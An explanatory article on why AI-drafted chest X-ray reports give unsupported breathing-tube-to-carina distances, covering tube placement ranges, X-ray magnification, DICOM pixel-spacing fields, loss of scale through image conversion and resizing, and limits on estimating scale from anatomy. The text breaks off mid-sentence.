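# Hallucinated measurements in AI-written chest X-ray reports: why an image without scale does not fix a distance

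## Breathing tubes, X-ray reports and the models that draft them

In a chest X-ray report, a radiologist (a doctor who specialises in medical images) describes what an X-ray of the chest shows. AI models can now draft these reports from the image. Their drafts often include distances in centimetres, most often from the tip of a breathing tube to the carina, the ridge where the windpipe divides into the two main airways. However, the models typically receive a resized image and no record of how many millimetres each pixel spans, so these distances are not based on measurement. Researchers call such numbers hallucinations, their general word for generated content with no basis in the input. A more capable model given the same input would have the same limit, but a system that can read the image file's header, the block of data that usually records the scale, would not.

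### The tube and the carina

The main part of a report is its *Findings* section. *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a detailed account of the images, covering normal and abnormal findings, the severity of abnormalities and changes since earlier examinations. The section also covers medical devices inside the patient. Of 3.1 million chest X-ray studies from the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, 23% had at least one catheter or tube, and the reports on those studies listed two on average.

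An endotracheal tube (ETT) is a flexible plastic tube that runs through the mouth or nose into the windpipe so that a machine can breathe for the patient. A balloon near its tip holds it in place and keeps stomach contents out of the lungs. A strip of X-ray-blocking material makes the tube visible on the image. A reader can almost always identify the carina too, on a good screen in a darkened room, according to Radiology Masterclass's teaching page *Chest X-ray*. *CLiP, catheter and line position dataset* (Tang, Seah and colleagues, 2021) instructed annotators to locate the carina where the lower walls of the left and right main bronchi, the airways to the two lungs, intersect. The tube-to-carina distance runs from that point up to the tip of the tube.

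A tube that sits too low can pass the carina and enter a single bronchus, usually the right one, so that the machine ventilates only one lung. *Position Classification of the Endotracheal Tube with Automatic Segmentation of the Trachea* reports that this lung overinflates while the other collapses, and the patient may suffer pressure injury and a shortage of oxygen, with a higher risk of death. A tube that sits too high can injure the vocal cords, according to the 2023 review *Chest X-ray Interpretation*, or it can slip out. *Continuous monitoring of endotracheal tube position with near infrared light* (2024) notes that the patient may then die if staff do not restore the airway quickly.

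Estimates of how often breathing tubes are misplaced vary widely. *Reading chest radiographs in the critically ill (Part I)*, a review for intensive care, reports misplaced tubes in 10% of patients and recommends a daily X-ray because the devices can move. Tang and colleagues cite up to 25% for adults who receive the tube outside an operating room. Wongveerasin, Tongdee and Saiviroonporn (2024), in *Deep learning for tubes and lines detection in critical illness*, cite 5 to 28%. In their own sample from intensive care units in Bangkok, an experienced radiologist classed 140 of 178 tubes as normal, 33 as borderline and 5 as abnormal. Part of the variation probably comes from how each group distinguishes tubes that are slightly off from those that need to be moved.

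### The safe range

The usual standard dates from 1976, when Goodman and colleagues wrote that the tip of an adult's tube should sit 5 cm above the carina, plus or minus 2 cm, with the neck in a neutral position. Later authors, including Tang and colleagues, often write this as 3 to 7 cm. In *FactCheXcker*, Heiman, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built software that corrects measurements in AI-written reports. They count a placement as correct only if the tip is between 3 and 7 cm above the carina.

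Other limits are in use. The intensive care review also recommends about 5 cm but accepts 2 cm as the minimal safe distance, which combined with the usual maximum of 7 cm gives a looser range of 2 to 7 cm. The 2024 paper on near infrared monitoring gives 2 to 5 cm for adults. Wongveerasin and colleagues treated anything under 3.5 cm or over 7 cm as borderline. A tube at 6 cm is therefore well placed by most of these standards and too high by one, while a tube at 2.5 cm is acceptable by some and not by others.

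The range has to be wide because the tip moves. The tube slides down the windpipe when the patient's chin drops towards the chest and moves up when the head tilts back. *Characteristics of lower airway parameters in an adult Asian population* (2024) cites average shifts of 0.6 to 1.9 cm downwards and 0.6 to 2.7 cm upwards. A tube with its tip 5 cm above the carina can move most of these distances without entering a bronchus or slipping out.

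A radiologist can also correct for posture when the lower jaw is visible in the image. The jaw's lower border lies over the fifth or sixth neck vertebra when the neck is neutral, according to Radiopaedia's *evaluation of endotracheal tube position*, and around the first chest vertebra when the neck is bent. *Chest X-ray Interpretation* recommends adjusting by up to 2 cm, upwards for a bent neck and downwards for an extended one.

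The correction is rough, though. *Endotracheal tube displacement during head and neck movements* (2016) measured the distance in 50 adults through a fibre-optic scope inside the tube and found a median of 5.0 cm in the neutral position. Bending the neck fully moved the tube down, as expected, in only 38 patients, and tilting the head back moved it up in only 34. In two patients the tube entered the right bronchus after the head was tilted back, the opposite of the expected movement. The paper calls the shifts unpredictable and advises staff to check the tube again after any such movement.

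### How a model drafts a report

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. A report-generating model is one trained or prompted to write the findings of a radiology report. A good example is Microsoft's MAIRA-2, which Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues (2024) describe in detail in *MAIRA-2*.

The model works on an image of 518 by 518 pixels. An image encoder, a neural network that turns pictures into numbers, divides the image into 37 rows of 37 square patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. It converts each of these 1,369 patches into a list of numbers called a visual token. A small second network, the adapter, converts these tokens into the form a language model uses for words. The language model receives them along with the reason for the examination, the views taken and the previous report, where these are available. It then writes the findings one token at a time, where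 a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the image and the text so far, and the program picks one.

The model is trained on pairs of images and radiologists' reports. It receives an image and the opening words of its report, and training adjusts the network to make the radiologist's actual next word more probable. Training minimises the sum of −log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁, image, context) over all the words wₜ of the report. For MAIRA-2, Bannur and colleagues used 510,848 examples from 226,077 patients, and trained the adapter and the language model while keeping the encoder fixed.

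Under this scheme, the model generates the digits of a distance as tokens, just as it generates words. It produces "4.5" the same way it produces "clear" or "normal", without measuring anything on the image.

The training reports contain many such numbers. In the test portion of MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of X-rays and reports from a Boston hospital, Heiman and colleagues counted 182 studies whose reports mention an endotracheal tube, and radiologists had left out the distance in only 45 of them. Cleaning the data does not necessarily remove the numbers. For MAIRA-X, the successor to MAIRA-2, Sharma and colleagues had a language model tidy the Mayo Clinic reports before training. They told it to replace every date and time with an underscore but to keep distances such as "5 cm". MAIRA-X thus learned from resized images and from reports that still gave distances in centimetres.

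Models of this kind have become good enough for hospitals to consider using them. In a blinded test of MAIRA-X, nine radiologists reviewed 600 studies and found critical errors in 4.6% of the AI-written reports, compared with 3.0% of the originals. Tube position remained a common source of error in both. Sharma and colleagues found that the positioning of endotracheal tubes accounted for 9% of all errors flagged in the human and AI reports combined, making it the fourth largest category. Across the 11 models that Heiman and colleagues examined, the tube accounted for an average of 78% of all concrete measurements, such as distances and sizes.

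### The 4.5 cm case

Bannur and colleagues compared MAIRA-2 with Med-Gemini, a medical model from Google, on four X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. Google's researchers had already published these X-rays with Med-Gemini's output. One is a portable X-ray of a woman who had needed a breathing tube because of bleeding inside the skull. The doctors who ordered it wanted to know the tube's position. There was no side view or earlier image for comparison.

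The radiologist's report placed the tip of the breathing tube over the middle of the windpipe, "approximately 3.7 cm from the carina". It also mentioned a feeding tube that ended in the upper left of the abdomen, clear lungs and a normal heart outline. MAIRA-2 produced much the same report but placed the tip of the breathing tube 4.5 cm from the carina. Med-Gemini's draft also gave a distance of 4.5 cm above the carina.

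Bannur and colleagues described both figures as hallucinated. They wrote that neither model could plausibly predict the correct distance, since "they have no information on scale". Agreement between two separately built models does not make the figure reliable, because both figures were guesses made without a scale. Both were 0.8 cm above the radiologist's value, or about a fifth too high.

Two radiologists independently reviewed the drafts. They found that neither draft had missed an observation and judged the two clinically equivalent. They considered Med-Gemini's statement that the feeding tube ended within the stomach more precise, and they liked the brevity of "Lungs are clear" in the MAIRA-2 draft.

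Their verdict is understandable, since both 3.7 and 4.5 cm lie within the 3 to 7 cm range and neither figure would lead anyone to move the tube. The two drafts also contained the same figure, so it could hardly affect a comparison between them. The verdict might have been different for a patient whose tube sat at 2.5 cm, outside that range, and whose draft put it at 4.5 cm. A single, mostly normal X-ray cannot show how often that happens.

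The example raises three questions. Why can't a model read the distance off the image when the tube's tip and the carina are both visible? Why does it write a number anyway? How much should that number count against an otherwise correct draft?

### Unsupported, wrong, or about a tube that is not there

"Hallucinated measurement" can refer to quite different faults. An **unsupported measurement** is a stated physical value that the model had no way to measure from its inputs, whether or not the value is right. A **measurement error** is the difference between the stated value and a reference value, which is usually the radiologist's figure and may itself be approximate. The **mean absolute error (MAE)** is the average size of this error over many images, ignoring its sign.

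A number can be unsupported whether or not it contains a measurement error. In the case above, the 4.5 cm is unsupported and the measurement error is 0.8 cm. Had MAIRA-2 written 3.7 cm, the error would have been zero, but the number would still have been unsupported because the model had no way to measure the distance. A radiologist who measures on a correctly scaled screen but clicks slightly below the tip of the tube gets a supported measurement that contains an error.

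Heiman and colleagues define "measurement hallucination" differently, as an inaccurate numerical value, so a guess that happens to be correct does not count as one. They distinguish it from "object hallucination", in which a model reports something that is not in the image, such as pneumonia in a healthy lung or a breathing tube in a patient who has none.

Reporting a tube that is not there is a different kind of mistake from the other two. A reader can usually tell from the image whether a tube is present, without knowing the scale. If the draft also gives a distance for the nonexistent tube, there is no true distance to compare it with, so the measurement error is undefined, although some scoring schemes still assign it a number.

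## How physical scale is lost between the detector and the model

Suppose the tip of a breathing tube sits 4.0 cm above the carina. Before a model receives the picture, the X-ray beam enlarges this distance on the detector, which divides the image into pixels. Software then often discards the record of pixel size, and resizing the image changes that size. The enlargement affects radiologists as well as models, but radiologists normally still have the record of pixel size.

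### Magnification

X-rays spread out from a small spot inside the X-ray machine. An object's shadow on the detector is therefore larger than the object, and it grows as the object moves away from the detector towards the source. The magnification factor M is

M = (source-to-detector distance) / (source-to-object distance)

A carina might lie 12 cm in front of the detector. For a portable X-ray, taken at the bedside, the source might be 100 cm from the detector and so 88 cm from the carina. The magnification, M, is then 100/88, or 1.14, and a 4.0 cm distance at the carina's depth covers about 4.5 cm of the detector. If the patient stands and the source is 180 cm from the detector, M is 180/168, or 1.07, and the same distance covers about 4.3 cm.

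Most patients with a breathing tube cannot stand, so the larger factor is more relevant to them. Portable views are also common in other acute patients. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Chest Radiograph Interpretation in the Emergency Department*, Huang, Neill and colleagues (2023) tested a report-generating model on 500 X-rays, 434 of them portable.

The factor also depends on how deep the carina lies, which varies with the patient's build. If the carina were 10 cm from the detector, the portable X-ray would show the 4.0 cm distance as 4.4 cm, and at 15 cm it would show 4.7 cm. A single flat image does not record depth. *DiCT* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives this loss of depth as one reason why models struggle with three-dimensional anatomy in X-rays. The formula also assumes that the tip and the carina lie at the same depth. If the line between them tilts towards the detector,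 its shadow is somewhat shorter, which offsets part of the enlargement.

A radiologist's on-screen ruler usually shows the length on the detector, so it would read 4.5 cm in the portable example. *Measurements in Radiography* (2018), a note from the Australian and New Zealand college of radiologists (RANZCR), explains that this is because equipment makers can't control where the patient is positioned. It adds that even "true size" most often means the size on the detector.

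Clinicians often ignore the difference. It is only 1 to 3% for the joints of a hand or foot, which rest almost on the detector. In the portable chest example it is 14%, enough to turn a true distance of 2.7 cm, just below the usual 3 cm limit, into 3.1 cm on the screen. RANZCR describes two ways to correct for the difference. Staff can measure the distances from the source to the patient and to the detector, although they must still estimate the depth of the body part. They can also place a marker of known length beside the body part, at the same distance from the detector, and compare its size in the image with its real size.

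The radiologist's 3.7 cm in the MAIRA-2 comparison was probably a length on the detector too. With the portable geometry above, it would correspond to about 3.3 cm in the patient's windpipe. The reports that models learn from therefore probably contain mostly detector lengths, along with some that a hospital's equipment or software has corrected for magnification.

### The scale in the image file

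Hospitals store X-rays as DICOM files, which combine the pixels with a header. Three header fields bear on length:

- **Imager Pixel Spacing** is the distance in millimetres between the centres of neighbouring pixels at the front of the detector housing. DICOM (2026), the 2026 edition of the standard, forbids any adjustment of this value for magnification.
- **Pixel Spacing** is the corresponding distance inside the patient, as DICOM (2024) defines it.
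- **Estimated Radiographic Magnification Factor** is M, the ratio of the two source distances, according to the positioning rules in DICOM (2024).

For an image that someone has corrected for magnification, the three are related by

Pixel Spacing = Imager Pixel Spacing / M

If the detector's pixels are 0.139 mm apart and M is 1.14, the spacing in the patient is 0.122 mm. The 4.0 cm distance covers 327 pixels of the original image. Multiplying 327 by 0.139 mm gives the 4.5 cm on the detector, and multiplying it by 0.122 mm gives the 4.0 cm in the patient.

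The name "Pixel Spacing" can mislead, because the standard also allows this field in an uncorrected image. Its value must then equal Imager Pixel Spacing, if that field is present, and so gives the spacing at the detector. When the two values differ, the equipment or an operator has made a correction, and an optional field records which kind. "GEOMETRY" means a correction for known or assumed magnification, and "FIDUCIAL" means a calibration against a visible object of known size. Either correction holds only near the centre of the beam and at one depth in the patient. If the file has Pixel Spacing but neither a calibration type nor any detector spacing, then according to DICOM no one can determine whether the image was corrected.

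DICOM requires different fields in its digital X-ray format than in its format for computed radiography, in which a scanner reads a reusable plate after the exposure. DICOM (2024) makes even the detector's spacing optional for computed radiography.

| Field | Digital X-ray format | Computed radiography format |
|---|---|---|
| Imager Pixel Spacing | Required | Optional |
| Pixel Spacing | Required only after calibration | Required only after calibration |
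| Estimated Radiographic Magnification Factor | Optional | Not among the listed fields |

A field can also be present but give the wrong length. In the digital format, the optional source-to-patient distance runs only to the surface of the table or support nearest the patient. According to DICOM, this distance is less useful for estimating magnification than one to a point inside the body, but equipment can realistically measure it. If that surface lies 5 cm in front of the detector, dividing the source-to-detector distance by this recorded distance gives a factor of 100/95, or 1.05, while the factor at the carina is 1.14. In the computed radiography rules, the same field is the distance to the centre of the field of view.

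Detector Element Spacing is also easy to misuse, because it describes the detector's physical sensors. Some detectors combine several sensors into one stored pixel, so DICOM warns against assuming that this value describes the image. For example, a detector with sensors 0.139 mm apart that merges them in blocks of two by two produces pixels 0.278 mm apart, so using the sensor spacing would halve every measured distance.

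A full correction needs the depth of the object, which someone usually has to estimate. DICOM (2026) gives an example from angiography, the X-ray imaging of blood vessels. The user estimates that the object lies 180 mm above the tabletop, which puts it 741.4 mm from the X-ray source. The detector is 983 mm from the source, so the magnification is 1.326, and a detector spacing of 0.2 mm corresponds to 0.151 mm at the object.

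Viewing software copes with missing fields in different ways. Intelerad's *Measurement Calibration for Projection Radiographic Images*, part of the manual for a hospital viewer, sets out which length the ruler shows:

- With a valid Imager Pixel Spacing and a magnification factor, the viewer corrects the length for magnification.
- With both spacings but no factor, it uses Pixel Spacing and tells the user that the X-ray equipment made the correction.
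- With Imager Pixel Spacing alone, it shows the length at the detector and labels it as such.
- With neither spacing, it counts in pixels until a user calibrates the ruler by hand.

The viewer treats Imager Pixel Spacing as invalid when it is smaller than Pixel Spacing, which would mean the X-ray had shrunk the anatomy. In that case, the viewer warns that the measurements are uncertain.

In Cornerstone.js, an open-source library for displaying medical images, *getPixelSpacingInformation.ts* follows a different order. It first looks for a stored magnification factor above 1, then tries to calculate one from the source distances, and only then compares the two spacings. For a file with Imager Pixel Spacing and both distances but no stored factor, one viewer could therefore show a detector length and the other a corrected length.

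Ausrad's *Measurement Calibration 11 12 13* (2019), a guide to the Synapse viewer, describes a ruler that reads 0.0 mm when the image has no pixel length information. The user can restore the scale by marking an object of known length. The zero makes the missing scale obvious, whereas a report-generating model without a scale writes a plausible distance.

### Conversion to ordinary image files

Many public collections of chest X-rays come as JPEG or PNG files without the DICOM header. In *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) explain that they converted the 377,110 images of MIMIC-CXR to JPEG because they considered DICOM hard for researchers outside medicine to understand and wanted everyone to work from the same converted images.

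Their program extracted the pixels from each DICOM file and rescaled the brightness to 256 levels. It inverted the image where necessary, increased the contrast and saved the result as a JPEG. These steps change the brightness of the pixels but not their number, and none copies the pixel spacing into the new file.

The loss is reversible in this case because the same images are still available from MIMIC-CXR in DICOM format. Heiman and colleagues converted pixel distances into centimetres using the pixel spacing from that collection and the image dimensions before and after resizing.

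CheXpert, a large collection from Stanford, and ChestX-ray14, from the US National Institutes of Health, also come as ordinary image files. *Collaborative Training of Medical Artificial Intelligence Models with non-uniform Labels* (2022) lists both, along with MIMIC-CXR-JPG, as ready to use in a standard image format. Two other collections in that project, VinDr-CXR and UKA-CXR, were available only as DICOM, and the researchers converted them to PNG. A publisher can still list the spacing in a separate table, but a model that receives only the image cannot use it.

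Conversion often includes a first reduction in image size. *Computer-aided abnormality detection in chest radiographs in a clinical setting via domain-adaptation* (2020) reports that the ChestX-ray14 files measure 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and describes reducing them and the MIMIC-CXR images to 256 by 256. If a program squeezes a rectangular X-ray into a square without cropping it, each pixel's height also stops matching its width. An original with 3,056 rows and 2,544 columns, spaced at 0.139 mm, would have pixels 1.66 mm high and 1.38 mm wide at 256 by 256, so a single spacing value would no longer describe the image.

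The missing scale mattered little while researchers used the collections mainly to train models that detect diseases. Johnson and colleagues supplied their images with 14 labels, such as pneumonia and fracture, none of which involves a distance. The lack of scale became a problem when models began to be trained on the report text.

Huang and colleagues noticed that a model trained on 900,000 chest X-rays sometimes gave inconsistent numbers, particularly for the position of breathing tubes relative to the carina. They pointed out that the training data "contained no indication of pixel scale, which is available to radiologists". They also mentioned that language models generally have difficulty with numerical reasoning, which a better model might overcome. The researchers did use the DICOM files to find out how staff had acquired each test image, and they showed this information to the doctors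 who rated the reports.

Researchers still train models this way. Lu and colleagues define their task using an X-ray, a question and an answer, but not pixel spacing. Yet they trained their models on 4,027 questions about lengths in real X-rays and tested them on another 244, measuring the errors in millimetres.

### Resizing for the model

Scale can be lost even when the images start as DICOM files, as happened with MAIRA-2. Bannur and colleagues shrank each original, keeping its proportions, until its shorter side measured 518 pixels, and saved it as a PNG. During training, they also cropped each image to its central 518 by 518 pixels.

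The text that accompanies the image does not restore the scale lost in resizing, because the prompt has no field for pixel spacing or the original dimensions. Its technique section may give the view or the patient's posture, and the previous report may contain a distance, but that distance refers to an earlier image.

Suppose the original's shorter side has 2,544 pixels, spaced 0.139 mm apart at the detector. Shrinking that side to 518 pixels makes each new pixel as wide as 2,544/518, or 4.91, old ones. The new spacing is 4.91 × 0.139 mm, or 0.68 mm, so a distance of 3.7 cm on the detector spans 54.2 pixels.

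If the original also had 2,544 pixels on its shorter side, but they were 0.160 mm apart, each pixel of the resized image would cover 0.79 mm, and the same 54.2 pixels would mean 4.3 cm. The pixel count does not distinguish the two cases. The second detector is wider, at 40.7 cm against 35.4 cm, so a given patient's chest would fill less of the picture. The next section covers whether anatomy can stand in for the missing scale.

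The same ambiguity affects comparisons over time. If the previous X-ray came from the first detector and the current one from the second, the gap could measure 54.2 pixels in both even though the distance on the detector had grown by 0.6 cm, and the tube would appear not to have moved.

Cropping every image to the same square leaves the pixel size unchanged but removes another clue to scale, the proportions of the original. An original of 3,056 by 2,544 pixels at 0.139 mm per pixel covers about 42.5 by 35.4 cm, close to the standard plate size of 43 by 35 cm. Someone who recognised those proportions could guess the plate size and work out the scale.

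In the first example, each of the image encoder's 14-pixel patches covers 9.6 mm of the detector, and the distance from tip to carina spans about four patches. The encoder can still represent details within a patch, so precision is not limited to the patch width. Smaller patches might help a model locate the tip and the carina more exactly, but without the image's physical scale it still could not convert the distance between them to millimetres.

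According to *MedVision* (2025), a benchmark for measurements on medical images, each vision-language model resizes, crops and pads images in its own way. The benchmark therefore adjusts the pixel size for each model before stating it. With the header's unadjusted value of 0.139 mm per pixel, a length of 54.2 pixels would come out as 0.75 cm, about a fifth of the correct length.

### From pixels to centimetres

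For an image resized in the way that MAIRA-2 requires, the full conversion is

L = n × (N / 518) × s / M

where L is the distance in the patient. The table gives the other terms, with values from the first example and the portable geometry above.

| Term | Meaning | Example | Does MAIRA-2 receive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | Pixels between tip and carina in the resized image | 54.2 | Yes, through the image |
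| 518 | Shorter side after resizing, in pixels | 518 | Yes, the same for every image |
| N | Shorter side of the original, in pixels | 2,544 | **Never** |
| s | Imager Pixel Spacing | 0.139 mm | **Never** |
| M | Magnification at the depth of the carina | 1.14 | **Never** |

These values give 3.3 cm in the patient. Without the division by M, the result is 3.7 cm, which is what a radiologist's ruler would usually show. A model that had located both points correctly could reproduce the radiologist's figure with only one more number, the 0.68 mm that each pixel of its resized image covers.

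## What can be inferred from an image without scale

A model that could work out those 0.68 mm from the image alone would not need the header. A short geometric argument shows that no method can do this exactly for every image. But patients vary in size only within limits, so a rough estimate is possible in principle.

### The scaling argument

Suppose a patient is 150 cm tall and has a breathing tube with an inner diameter of 7.0 mm that ends 2.7 cm above the carina. The X-ray source is 100 cm from the detector, the carina is 12 cm in front of the detector, and the detector is 35.4 cm wide. If all these lengths were a fifth larger, the patient would be 180 cm tall and the tube's inner diameter would be 8.4 mm. The source would be 120 cm from the detector, the carina would be 14.4 cm in front of the detector, and the detector would be 42.5 cm wide. The tube would then end 3.24 cm above the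 carina.

The magnification stays the same, because 100/88 and 120/105.6 both equal 1.14. Every shadow and the detector are a fifth larger, so each outline covers the same share of the image. Once software has shrunk the shorter side of each image to 518 pixels, the outlines coincide. In the conversion formula above, n and M are unchanged and only the product N × s has grown, but the model never receives that product.

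A model that receives the same picture and the same prompt twice produces the same answer, or the same spread of answers if the program picks tokens at random. Let I be the picture, f(I) the model's answer, L the smaller distance and k the enlargement. To be right both times, the model would need

f(I) = L and f(I) = kL

which is impossible unless k is 1. The best compromise lies halfway between the two distances and misses each by (k − 1)L/2. Here that is an answer of 2.97 cm, which is wrong by 0.27 cm for both patients. It also falls on the wrong side of the usual 3 cm limit for the taller one. The argument assumes nothing about how f works, so a larger network or more training does not get around it.

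An image's brightness is probably only a weak clue to body size. A thicker body absorbs more X-rays, but staff compensate with a stronger exposure, and software then rescales the brightness.

The same limit applies to photographs, because an X-ray and a photograph are both projections through a single point, either the X-ray source or the centre of the lens. *Single View Metrology*, the standard work by Criminisi and colleagues, shows how to compute the distance between parallel planes from one photograph, but only up to a common scale factor. Ratios of lengths within such a plane can be computed without a scale. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Single View Metrology in the Wild*, call the scale ambiguity "inherent to the projective nature of image formation" and write that resolving it takes additional information.

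### Real patients do not come in all sizes

That additional information can be knowledge of how large things usually are. Zhu and colleagues trained a network to recover the scale of street scenes and other photographs from the people and cars in them. They gave it typical heights of 1.70 m for people, give or take 0.09 m, and 1.59 m for cars, give or take 0.21 m. A scale based on one person's height is therefore uncertain by about 5%, and one based on a car's height by about 13%.

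Recent work uses vision-language models for the same task. *OfficeTwin* (2026) reconstructs offices in three dimensions from video. The model picks an object that faces the camera and supplies its real width and height, and the software scales the whole room to match. *Metric-Bench* (2026) also has models use reference objects in indoor scenes, on the grounds that people judge size this way.

The equivalent in a chest X-ray would be to find a bone of typical size and divide that size by the number of pixels the bone spans. In the example from the previous section, each pixel of the resized image covers 0.60 mm at the depth of the carina. Suppose the fourth chest vertebra (T4) is 18.3 mm high and, for simplicity, lies at the same depth, so that it spans 30.4 pixels. A model that had learned the usual height of T4 could divide 18.3 by 30.4, recover the 0.60 mm, and convert the 54.2 pixels between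 tip and carina into 3.3 cm.

This method fails to the extent that the patient differs from the typical one. Real bodies do sometimes come close to scaled copies of each other, particularly in children. *Ideal Depth of Endotracheal Intubation at the Vocal Cord Level* found that windpipe length in children with heart disease followed body height closely:

windpipe length (cm) = 0.0699 × height (cm) + 0.851

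Height accounted for 96% of the variation in windpipe length. The formula gives a length of 7.8 cm for a child 100 cm tall and 9.9 cm for one 130 cm tall, so the second child is 30% taller and has a windpipe 27% longer. *Tracheal Length Measurement in Intubated Neonates* reported windpipe lengths from 22 to 64 mm in newborns, including premature ones, so the longest was almost three times the shortest.

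### Anatomy as a ruler

Adults also vary, though less. *AI-based CT assessment of 3117 vertebrae reveals significant sex-specific vertebral height differences* (Palm, Thangamani and colleagues, 2025) reports spine measurements from 262 adults, taken on CT images, which have a known scale. T4 averaged 18.3 mm in men and 16.8 mm in women. If a model used the women's average for the man in the example above, it would put the tube at 3.0 cm instead of 3.3 cm. Sex is often apparent from a chest X-ray or its accompanying text, so a model might avoid that mistake, but people of the same sex also differ.

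Measuring more vertebrae is of limited help. Palm and colleagues also divided the height of each vertebra by the heights of the others and found no significant difference between men and women in these ratios. Men's spines are larger but have much the same proportions, which is roughly what the scaling argument assumes. A model that measured ten vertebrae could average out its errors in locating their edges, but it still could not determine whether the whole spine was large or small. The sample excluded fractured and badly worn vertebrae and included nobody over 54, so vertebrae are probably a less reliable guide to scale in elderly patients.

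The windpipe is an obvious alternative because the tube lies inside it, at almost the same depth as the distance to be estimated. Adhikari, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Anatomic reference measures for central airway anatomy in Indian adults*, measured its length on CT in 503 people and found a mean of 105.4 mm with a standard deviation of 9.4 mm, or 8.9% of the mean. *Characteristics of lower airway parameters in an adult Asian population* reports a mean of 97.9 mm in 80 cadavers, with a standard deviation of 8.6 mm, or 8.8%.

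Ge, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *The lengths of trachea and main bronchus in Chinese Shanghai population*, found a mean length of 13.3 cm in 153 patients, with individual values from 9.9 to 16.0 cm. Much of the gap between this mean and the other two arises because Ge and colleagues measured from the vocal cords, while the other two studies started lower, at the cricoid cartilage. A model that learned one definition and applied it where the other was intended would be off by a quarter or more, even for an average patient. The windpipe also stretches and shortens with posture, and its upper end may lie outside a chest X-ray.

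Knowing the patient's height would narrow the estimate only a little. In the cadavers, height correlated weakly with the distance from vocal cords to carina, with a coefficient of 0.32, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Ge and colleagues found coefficients of 0.71 in men but 0.39 in women.

The windpipe is visible on most chest X-rays, but its width varies too much between people to provide a reliable scale. Adhikari and colleagues found a mean width of 15.9 mm at mid-chest, with a standard deviation of 2.6 mm. *Comparison of Tracheal Diameter Measurements on Radiograph Versus Computed Tomography* reports a mean of 16.3 mm on the X-rays of 120 men, with a standard deviation of 3.6 mm, or 22% of the mean. In *Comparison of Tracheal Diameter Measured by Chest X-Ray and by Computed Tomography*, Sakuraba, Serita and colleagues (2010) found no correlation between windpipe width on CT and height,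 weight or body mass index in 200 patients.

### Tubes, markers and earlier reports

Manufactured objects have sizes that don't depend on the patient, which should make them better references for scale. The breathing tube is the most convenient because it lies at the right depth, but adult tubes have inner diameters from 6.5 to 8.5 mm, so a model that assumed 7.5 mm could be off by 13%. Even if the notes gave the size, 7.5 mm would cover only about 12 pixels of the resized image, and misplacing one edge by a pixel would change the scale by 8%.

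The marks printed on the tube would help only if they showed up on the X-ray and the brand were known. The cadaver study also measured 30 tubes from seven brands. Among tubes with an inner diameter of 7.5 mm, the distance from the vocal cord mark to the tip ranged from 72 to 106 mm.

Electrodes on the skin and the lead letters that mark left and right have fixed sizes too, although these differ between products. The larger problem is that they lie at a different depth from the anatomy being measured. In the portable example, an electrode on the front of the chest might be 22 cm from the detector. Its magnification is then 100/78, or 1.28, compared with 1.14 at the carina. A model that used the electrode's exact diameter as a ruler would report a true distance of 4.0 cm at the carina's depth as 3.5 cm. A side marker lying on the detector has almost no magnification, so using it as a ruler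 would give the length on the detector.

Orthopaedic surgeons face this problem when they choose the size of an artificial hip from an X-ray. *Calibration Markers for Digital Templating in Total Hip Arthroplasty* (Boese, Lechler and colleagues, 2015) compared the magnification of markers outside and inside the body on 100 pelvic X-rays and found correlations of only 0.30 to 0.36.

The scaling argument does not apply to an image that contains a ruler, because the ruler's marks are a known distance apart. *Automatic Calculation of Resolution in Lateral Cephalogram Based on Scale Mark Detection* (2019) describes a program that reads such a ruler on side-view X-rays of the skull. It finds the first and tenth major marks, which are 45 mm apart, and divides 45 mm by the number of pixels between them. A model could do the same with a chest X-ray that included a ruler, provided the edge with the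 ruler had not been cropped off.

An earlier report can also supply the scale if the model receives the earlier image with it. Suppose the report gives a distance of 5.0 cm and the gap in the earlier image spans 73 pixels. Each pixel then covers 0.68 mm of the detector, and a gap of 54.2 pixels in the current image would be 3.7 cm. This works only if both images have the same scale. If the new one came from the second detector described in the previous section, the true figure would be 4.3 cm. The earlier distance must also have been measured, because if a model had guessed it, the new figure would be based on that guess.

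### Studies that estimate size from X-rays

Several groups have trained networks to predict physical quantities from chest X-rays, with some success. A team at Nagasaki University used more than 14,000 X-rays to predict body height. Morton (2023) reports in *X-ray-based AI can help identify malnourished bedridden patients* that the predictions correlated with recorded height at 0.855 in men and 0.81 in women. If the men's heights varied as much as those in the Shanghai study, the predictions for men would have an uncertainty of about 2.7 cm, or less than 2% of height.

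That result is impressive, but all the X-rays showed standing patients, and most patients with a breathing tube are lying down. The network also may not have needed to judge size from proportions, because if the images shared a similar pixel size, taller patients would have had longer lungs in pixels.

Lung volume is a harder test because it varies with the cube of length, so an error of 10% in every length produces an error of about 30% in the volume. Schultheiss, Schmette and colleagues (2021), in *Per-Pixel Lung Thickness and Lung Capacity Estimation on Chest X-Rays*, tested a network on X-rays of 45 patients who had also had a CT scan. Taking the patient's diameter into account reduced the error to 0.69 litres, which suggests that one real length added information the network had not extracted from the image.

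In *A deep learning-based model to estimate pulmonary function from chest x-rays*, Ueda, Matsumoto and colleagues developed a model across several institutions for the related task of estimating lung function. Age and sex predict lung volume and leave traces in an X-ray, so such a model can draw on them. The pixels therefore contain some indirect information about absolute size.

### The error floor

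The distance is the pixel spacing multiplied by the number of pixels, so a relative error in the spacing becomes the same relative error in the distance. If the spacing has a relative uncertainty σ, the distance L has an uncertainty of at least about

σ × L

even when the model locates both points perfectly. With σ = 10%, a distance of 4 cm is uncertain by 0.4 cm.

*Rigid Bodies as Accidental Seismoscopes* (2026) applies the same reasoning to an uncalibrated recording of an earthquake, using roadside posts of known height to set the scale. Any error in the scale produces a proportional error in the results. The largest uncertainties came from deciding what counted as the top of a post and how tall the posts were. Pixel noise mattered less. Similarly, a sharper chest X-ray would not reduce an error that comes from the assumed size of a vertebra.

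Locating the tube tip and the carina also introduces error. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Development of Automatic Endotracheal Tube and Carina Detection*, trained a network to find both points on 1,842 portable X-rays. It misplaced the tip by 4.1 mm on average and the carina by 4.8 mm, and the distance between them was off by 5.5 mm. The two location errors partly cancel in the distance when both points shift the same way.

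If the two sources of error are independent, they combine as the sides of a right-angled triangle do. With 0.4 cm from the scale and 0.5 cm from localisation, the total is

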